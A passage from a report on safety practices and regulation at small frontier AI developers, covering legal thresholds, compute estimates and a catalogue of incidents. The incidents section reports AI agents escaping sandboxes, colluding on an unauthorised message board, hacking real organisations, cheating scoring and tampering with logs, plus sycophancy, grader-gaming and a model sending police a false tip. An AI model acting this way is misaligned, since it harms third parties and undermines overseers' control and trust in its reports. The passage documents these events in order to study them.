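A written framework takes little work to produce because METR's template supplies much of the text. The November 2025 version marks which passages come from the EU's rules, which from California's SB 53 and which from neither, so a company can see what it would be adding voluntarily. METR says it does not consider the template state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

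Filling in the blanks takes more work than copying the text. For every severe risk, the company has to define at least one level of danger beyond what its current models can do and estimate when they might reach it. It also has to explain why it chose its testing points. A company can't do this well before it has run some evaluations, so a framework written in the first month will contain a lot of guesses. Revising it later is easy enough, unless the company has made promises it will want to withdraw.

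A company of thirty people can start incident response inexpensively by making sure everyone knows whom to call, who can switch off access to the model and which authority to notify. Protecting employees who report problems is also inexpensive, and CSIS says it is widely regarded as highly effective.

A company can write a policy giving someone the authority to stop a release in one paragraph. Getting people to accept that authority is harder, and the Stanford findings on staff turnover are a reason to establish it while the company has ten employees.

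Other parts of the template assume a bigger organisation. It requires a company to assign oversight of risk, ownership of risk, support and independent assurance, which can be four separate departments in a company of 3,000. In a company of 30, the person who ran the tests may also be the only one qualified to check them, and giving that person the title of internal auditor would not make the checks independent. Hiring an outside reviewer for a few weeks a year makes more sense at that size.

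The timings below are judgements based on how each practice works. Nobody has measured them at small frontier developers.

| Practice | When a small developer should start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying weights, with logs | At once | It takes days, and nobody can recreate missing logs |
| Incident contacts and a rule on who can stop a release | At once | Both are nearly free, and the rule is harder to introduce later |
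| Framework adapted from the template | Before the first release | The text is free, but the thresholds depend on test results |
| Automated evaluations | Before the first large training run | Early results leave time to change the model |
| Filtering of hazardous training data | Before pretraining | Adding it later means training the model again |
| Evaluation staff and outside testers | Months before release | Specialists are scarce and need access |
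| Level 3 security | Well before training a model that needs it | Researchers' tools and habits have to change |
| Internal audit and a permanent team for each risk | After reaching several hundred staff | A smaller company would be checking its own work |

### What the law requires

If the trigger prediction is right, the legal thresholds matter a lot. California's are based on both computing power and revenue, while the EU's main threshold is based only on computing power.

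California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Anthropic. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out the duties in a near-final version of the bill, which defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

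For the EU, the main lines come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, basic | Above 10^26 operations, at any revenue | Publish a short report on each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| SB 53, full | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Also publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report the results |
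| EU AI Act, basic | Usually above 10^23 operations, for models that produce language, or images or video from text | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it against cyberattack |

The basic duties in California involve little safety work. The report on a new model includes its release date, languages and intended uses. A company with $400 million in revenue could satisfy that part of the law without testing the model for anything dangerous. The company may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to go into detail.

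A small developer does have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A small developer could therefore have its weights stolen and have no duty under this part of the law to tell the state.

The revenue test also takes effect after a delay. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2026 becomes "large" in January 2027. But the test includes affiliates' revenue, so a takeover can change a company's status quickly. If Nvidia bought Reflection, as it has reportedly discussed, their combined revenue would be far above $500 million, and the full duties would apply once Reflection began training a model using more than 10^26 operations.

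Lawmakers loosened the bill's requirements as it went through the legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, among other changes. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Reflection spends $1 million on computing in about five hours, so a developer like it would have more reason to worry about bad publicity than about the fine.

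The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has the same two thresholds as California's full duties, according to CSIS. Earlier drafts would have covered cheaper models and required outside evaluations, but lawmakers dropped both provisions. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours under the New York law, compared with the usual 15 days in California. By June 2026, Illinois lawmakers had approved S.B. 315, which kept mandatory outside evaluations.

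In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override state AI laws. A June executive order set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is a systemic risk, whatever the developer's revenue. A company of 30 people with such a model faces the same presumption as Google, although the company can contest it, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. The same article adds that a developer can't avoid the presumption by distilling a large model into a small one (training the small model to imitate it), because the computing used for the large model counts too.

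According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence can skip some of the documentation if they don't charge for the model and they publish its weights and information about how it works. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and they lose the exemption if the model poses a systemic risk.

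PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives August 2026 as the start of full enforcement, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The €15 million figure matters more for a startup with little revenue, because 3 percent of its turnover would be a small amount.

### Whether Beam crosses the line

For an open-weight developer like Reflection, crossing the 10^25 line would mean both the heavier European duties and the loss of the open-source exemption.

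A common rule of thumb puts the computing for pretraining at

6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to learn from it. The other parameters are not used for that token. A model with 23 billion active parameters would therefore reach 10^25 operations after about 72 trillion tokens. Reflection AI reports 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion training tokens for Beam, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of 10^25.

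PPC Land reports that developers have to count fine-tuning and synthetic data generation along with pretraining, so a model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning should count too. Two rough ways of estimating how much these attempts added give quite different answers.

One estimate starts from the hardware. Reinforcement learning used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining. If each chip performed as many operations per hour in both stages, reinforcement learning added at least 5.7 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to at least 9.0 × 10^24. If pretraining took 24 days or fewer, each chip was working faster than this estimate assumes, and the total passes 10^25.

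This method probably overestimates the total, because chips sit idle much of the time while a model generates its attempts one token at a time. The alternative is to count tokens. Beam made over 100 million attempts, and generating and learning from a token takes about eight operations per active parameter, so the attempts would have had to average about 356,000 tokens to bring the total to 10^25 operations. Beam can handle a million tokens at once, so that average is possible, but it would be very long for a typical coding or mathematics problem. If the average was 50,000 tokens, reinforcement learning added only 0.9 × 10^24 operations.

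Beam is therefore probably below the European threshold, but not by a wide margin on the less favourable estimate. Both estimates leave out the training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the token count does not account for the extra computation that long texts require.

The total can also rise after release, because the Commission's guidelines treat later development by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle. Reflection AI found that Beam kept improving with more reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. If the company continues training it, Beam could cross the threshold months after its original weights became public.

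California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. At the pace of the hardware estimate, 10,500 GPUs would take about 16 months to reach it. Beam is far below that threshold. But because SB 53 also counts models still in training, Reflection could become a frontier developer under the law on the first day of a training run meant to exceed it.

### Whether small developers should be exempt

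The argument for exempting small companies is that safety rules burden them proportionally more. A safety framework takes roughly as long to write for one model as for ten, and a startup's only safety researcher might spend a month on reports that a large company would pass to its legal department. Anthropic argues that rules should apply only to established developers of the most capable models, to avoid burdening startups whose models carry little risk of catastrophe. This support for exempting startups is not obviously self-serving, since a large company might gain from rules that held its smaller competitors back.

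Many startups' models pose little extra danger. If a company's model is weaker than one anybody can download, a 100-page risk assessment is mostly a waste of its time. If having to write one kept newcomers out, a handful of very large companies would have the market to themselves.

The case against an exemption is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, which neither the developer's revenue nor its training costs measure. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. The Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to illustrate the point a few months later with its R1 model. According to CSIS, R1 reportedly cost only about $6 million, though the experiments that led to it seem to have cost far more.

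Methods also spread quickly. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, an ability that makes a leading laboratory tighten its security in January may be available from a much smaller company by December, possibly using computing power below every American threshold.

California's computing threshold is a crude measure of capability, but it exempts most weak models, and a company knows in advance roughly whether it will cross it. The revenue threshold is harder to justify. At Beam's pace, 10^26 operations would take up to about 120 million GPU-hours, or some $370 million at $3 an hour. A company that can raise that much from investors for one training run can also raise $5 million for evaluations, whatever it earned last year.

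Small frontier developers below the revenue threshold still have to report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but they are exempt from the duties that would require them to look for that risk.

Lawmakers have considered thresholds based on spending instead. A bill pending in Michigan would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on all its models in a year. At its current rate of spending, Reflection would pass $100 million in about three weeks. A spending threshold would cover well-funded startups with no revenue, but it would also give companies a reason to define spending on a model narrowly.

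The EU addresses this by letting regulators designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. California considered but dropped a weaker version that would have required the attorney general to go back to the legislature before covering smaller developers. Designation can cover an unexpectedly dangerous model, but only after somebody notices the danger. Thousands of people may have already downloaded an open-weight model by then.

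A threshold based on capability would fit the risk better. The European code's security exemption already works roughly this way, since it depends on whether a better model is free to download. Beam would be exempt from the heavier duties because stronger open models exist, but a 30-person company with an unusually capable model would have to meet them. But a developer would have to test its model to find out whether it exceeds the threshold, so at least the cheap automated tests would have to be compulsory for everyone.

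California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027 to recommend whether the state should change its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

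## Incidents and insiders' accounts at AI developers

Accidents, like laws and customers, can push a company to adopt a practice it lacks. AI developers have had several public accidents since January 2025, and they usually changed something soon afterwards. DeepSeek is the only company in the table that was small at the time. The others mainly help show whether the pattern ends once a company has grown.

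| Developer | Staff | Missing or ineffective practice | What happened | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | About 200 | Access control on a database | Strangers could read users' conversations | DeepSeek closed the access |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | About 3,000 | A test for flattery before release | An update made ChatGPT flatter its users | New tests, and power to block a release over a model's behaviour |
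| xAI, May 2025 | Over 1,000 by August | A review of prompt changes that staff couldn't bypass | Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | Public prompts, stricter review, round-the-clock monitoring |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Thousands | Containment that held during a security test | AI agents broke into another company | Outside investigation, slower releases |
| Anthropic, reported July 2026 | Thousands | More than one layer of protection around security tests | Models got into three organisations' systems | Real-time monitoring, rules for outside testers |
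| Anthropic, reported October 2026 | Thousands | Limits on what a model could do on live websites | A model sent the police a false tip | No live web access in internal evaluations |

### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous within days in January 2025. That month, as Fortune (2025) reported, researchers at the security firm Wiz took only minutes to find a DeepSeek database that anyone could reach over the internet without a password. It held internal operating data and many user conversations, and anyone who found it could have taken full control of it. The researchers told DeepSeek, which closed off access.

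Under the option model, the open database was toxic debt, since a stranger could have copied the conversations on any day. A lack of money can't explain the missing password, because adding one is free. I suspect everyone was busy with the model and nobody had the job of looking for open databases. The timing fits the surveys of technical debt, in which old shortcuts began to cause problems once customers arrived.

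If anyone did copy the conversations, the users bore most of the harm. DeepSeek could fix its side of the problem almost immediately, so it had little reason to regret not acting sooner. Closing one database is also a smaller step than adopting a safety practice, and outsiders can't tell a company that now checks all its systems every week from one that only set a single password.

### Three Grok failures in five months

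xAI already had the relevant practice, at least on paper. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. Somebody had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and had got round the company's review of such changes. In a statement that VentureBeat printed, xAI promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees changing them without review, and to set up a team that would watch for bad answers day and night.

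Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Any changes xAI made after that did not stop an employee from getting past the review three months later.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model. The update had been live for 16 hours. The controls from May were aimed mostly at employees who edit the prompt without permission, so they may not have covered this update.

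xAI did add controls after something went wrong, as the trigger prediction implies, but they were narrow and the next failure came from somewhere else. Publishing the prompts was probably the most useful change, because outsiders can check whether xAI keeps doing it. They have to take its word for the rest.

### The test OpenAI didn't have

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

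A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came to be released. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in reinforcement learning. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this change and several others, which had each looked fine alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

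OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. But asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to find out whether it is too eager to please them. The company's other tests also looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

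OpenAI already knew about the risk of sycophancy. Its published rules for how models should behave discouraged it, its staff had been discussing it for a while, and its researchers were studying whether people become emotionally reliant on a model. But none of that work had reached the release process. Similarly, most startup teams in the software surveys claimed to know better practices than they followed.

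Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It said that problems such as deception or a bad personality could now block a release even when the numbers looked good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, and it planned an extra stage in which volunteers would try some models early.

OpenAI admits in its account that its tests were too narrow and that it should have listened to its testers. This is regret about a decision made in one week, rather than about not having set up better testing years earlier. OpenAI also says that people had used ChatGPT much less for deeply personal advice a year earlier. A sycophancy test would have seemed less urgent then, so part of the need for it came with growth.

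The company could also undo most of the damage quickly, which an open-weight developer couldn't have done. Its staff changed the system prompt on Sunday night and restored the old model over about 24 hours, starting on Monday.

### One company's accident as another's trigger

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, and each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test.

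In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, sometimes by tampering with logs. OpenAI had containment in place, but the agents escaped through a flaw that was unknown at the time. A company can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, but it can monitor agents for misbehavior, and an attack lasting several days suggests that OpenAI's monitoring was too weak or too slow.

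PBS reported that Anthropic responded to OpenAI's accident by searching the records of more than 141,000 evaluation runs for signs that its models had reached the internet from environments that should have been closed. It found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic did not know about it for about three months.

According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking to measure what they could do. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment,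 where it needed several.

Anthropic paused its security evaluations and added some of those layers. A monitoring program now blocks an agent that tries to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who receive models with reduced safeguards must check before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and must tell the model explicitly what it may not touch.

Better configuration would have prevented the break-ins but not changed the model's tendency to attack. When Anthropic later altered a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, its Mythos 5 model still took offensive actions.

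This case matters for small developers because they depend more on outside testers than Anthropic does. A 30-person company that sends its model to a testing firm may have nobody who could spot a misconfigured sandbox at the firm. But if the firm has already adopted Anthropic's rules, its smaller clients may get the same protection without asking for it.

### Repairs that came before the accidents

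Anthropic began two large clean-ups in April, before it knew about any break-in. These clean-ups are the best evidence so far that a frontier developer can build up the kind of debt that software startups describe.

One problem involved reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks and automatic scoring that Anthropic uses to train its models. Anthropic had tools for finding badly made environments, which let a model score well by cheating, but by spring 2026 its staff were producing environments faster than the tools and reviewers could check them. The company also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which developers avoid because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. It traced this to several configuration errors and found other problems that it attributed to "messy code accumulating over time".

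It froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. Over 10 percent of the environments needed repairs.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. If the engineers spent two months on this, Anthropic diverted 25 years of engineering time from product work. Reflection AI has about 230 employees, so it couldn't reassign 150 engineers.

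This looks like the predicted difficulty of adopting safety practices late, but there is no early start to compare it with. Much of what Anthropic repaired in April hadn't existed a year before, and the company attributes the urgency partly to having built a model worth stealing. Starting early would probably have helped most with access to the weights, because employees form habits around whatever access they have.

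Anthropic also tested what happens when a model is trained without one of the company's safeguards. Software researchers can't run an equivalent experiment, because they can't rerun a startup's history without its tests. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that its reviews had flagged as open to cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy an automatic grader. Before this training, the model did nothing as bad in the security simulations. The experiment exaggerates the danger of skipping the review, because a careless developer would train on a mixture of good and bad environments. Even so, it is direct evidence that neglected training code can produce a more dangerous model.

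These clean-ups do not clearly fit the trigger prediction, because no public accident prompted them. Anthropic had seen warning signs, however. In February, for example, it discarded three days of training because a model had learned to tailor its answers to its graders. But if a warning from a company's own monitoring counts as "something goes wrong", almost any improvement fits the prediction, and the prediction is no longer very informative.

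### A false tip to the police

The clean-ups that began in April didn't prevent a different kind of accident that summer. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model filled in the page's form as if it might have information about a case. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

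Anthropic told the police about the false tip-off on October 7, 81 days after its AI submitted it. The police called the behaviour "unacceptable", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*. The company had discovered this group of incidents in late September, according to a White House statement in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). In other incidents in the group, models exploited basic software flaws to run commands or got round restrictions on public data. Anthropic said the incidents had minimal impact.

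Anthropic is now changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Testing on copies of websites is less realistic, because customers use Claude on real ones.

Anthropic's August fixes focused on hacking tests and on models escaping from sandboxes. A model that was allowed to use the web and filled in the wrong form hadn't escaped, so a search for escapes could easily have missed it. Like xAI, though with far more care, Anthropic was fixing the kind of failure it had just seen. Having thousands of employees helped it find and report the false tip later, but it still went through this stage of reacting to the latest failure.

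### People who worked inside

Company reports leave out a lot, some of which former employees can supply. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, left the company in June 2025 and published an essay, *Reflections on OpenAI*, the following month. He had already seen a startup grow as a co-founder of the software company Segment, and he wrote that he did not leave OpenAI because of a personal dispute.

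OpenAI grew from about 1,000 employees to over 3,000 in the year he was there. By his account, growing that fast breaks almost everything, from reporting lines to how teams release products. Coding styles varied with engineers' backgrounds. Google veterans wrote libraries built for enormous traffic, while new PhDs wrote throwaway notebooks. Several teams had written their own version of the same tool. Many engineers had come from Meta, and he thought the company resembled early Meta.

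This is close to what Coleman and O'Connor heard from Irish managers, though OpenAI was nearly twenty times the size of the largest company they studied. It supports the experience prediction for engineering. French-Owen was fairly positive about safety. He found more people working on it than he had expected, mostly on practical problems such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons, and thought OpenAI should publish more of their work. He wasn't on a safety team, so I would trust his account of the code more than his account of safety.

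Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, was much less positive. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Leike had been arguing with the company's leaders for some time and joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month. He had also seen more of the safety work than almost anyone else who has spoken about it.

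Leike's complaint doesn't fit the startup finding very well. A startup that adopts testing late is improving, whereas Leike described a company that already had safety staff and plans and gave them lower priority as its products succeeded. The weakened pledges of 2025 and 2026 resemble his account more than they resemble anything in the software studies.

One of the three outside investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI, studying what the agents did and why. Their task did not include finding out who had decided how much monitoring the test needed, or whether anyone had asked for more.

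All these accounts concern OpenAI, and small developers will probably produce fewer. A company of 30 has hardly any former employees, and its investors and customers could easily work out who had written an anonymous complaint. Until May 2024, OpenAI also pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Another company could do the same without outsiders hearing about it.

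### Accidents that nobody finds

The table includes only cases where something went wrong and people heard about it. It leaves out developers that put off the same practices and had no trouble, just as interviews with surviving startups leave out those that closed. We therefore can't estimate from these six accidents and the repairs that followed how often putting off a practice leads to an accident, or how many companies adopt practices without having had one.

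A company has to notice an accident before it can react. DeepSeek learned about its database from outsiders. Anthropic found its break-ins because it had kept records of 141,000 runs and had people and programs to search them. It found the false tip more than two months after the event. A small developer that keeps no logs of its tests could have had an agent do the same things in April and still not know about it.

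So an accident is least likely to trigger better practices at the companies that most need them. It also means counting known incidents is a bad way to compare developers. Anthropic has reported more incidents than DeepSeek, but I doubt this is because it is more careless.

The easiest response for a small developer is probably to keep transcripts of what its agents do in tests, even if nobody has time to read them yet. When another company reports an accident, the developer can then search its transcripts for similar accidents. Anthropic ran such a search in July, and a company of 30 people could run a smaller one.

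### Whether anyone regrets waiting

Several of the companies came close to saying they should have acted earlier. OpenAI said it made the wrong decision, and Anthropic said it had needed more layers of defence than it had. Fortune's (2026) coverage of Anthropic's pause quoted a call to pause "proactively" next time, before anything went wrong.

Such statements are weak evidence of regret. A company that has just embarrassed itself in public has to say something, and apologising is easy. In its first statement about sycophancy, OpenAI said "We fell short" and not much else. The programmer Simon Willison criticised that statement as thin but later compared the longer version to a good report on a system failure (Willison, 2025). The longer version is better evidence because it identifies a decision that somebody could have made differently. Giving something up is stronger evidence still, so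 Anthropic's roughly two months without most new features count for more than any of the apologies.

The clearest case of a founder at a small frontier developer discussing a lapse shows hardly any regret. In January 2024, when Mistral had a few dozen employees, the weights of one of its unreleased models appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked them. He described it as an old model and said the company had made good progress since. Mistral gives away the weights of many of its models, so the leak did it little harm and gave Mensch little reason to wish for better security. The publicity may even have helped the company.

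None of the statements above comes from a founder of a small frontier developer who wishes the company had started on evaluations, weight security or a safety framework sooner, so the regret prediction is untested for these companies. Klotins and colleagues asked founders directly, some of them after the company had closed. Reflection and Thinking Machines released their first models only this year. Their founders also have investors to reassure, and a lawyer would advise them not to write that they should have tested more.

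Former employees of companies that have stopped competing could speak more freely. The people who left Inflection for Microsoft would be good to ask.
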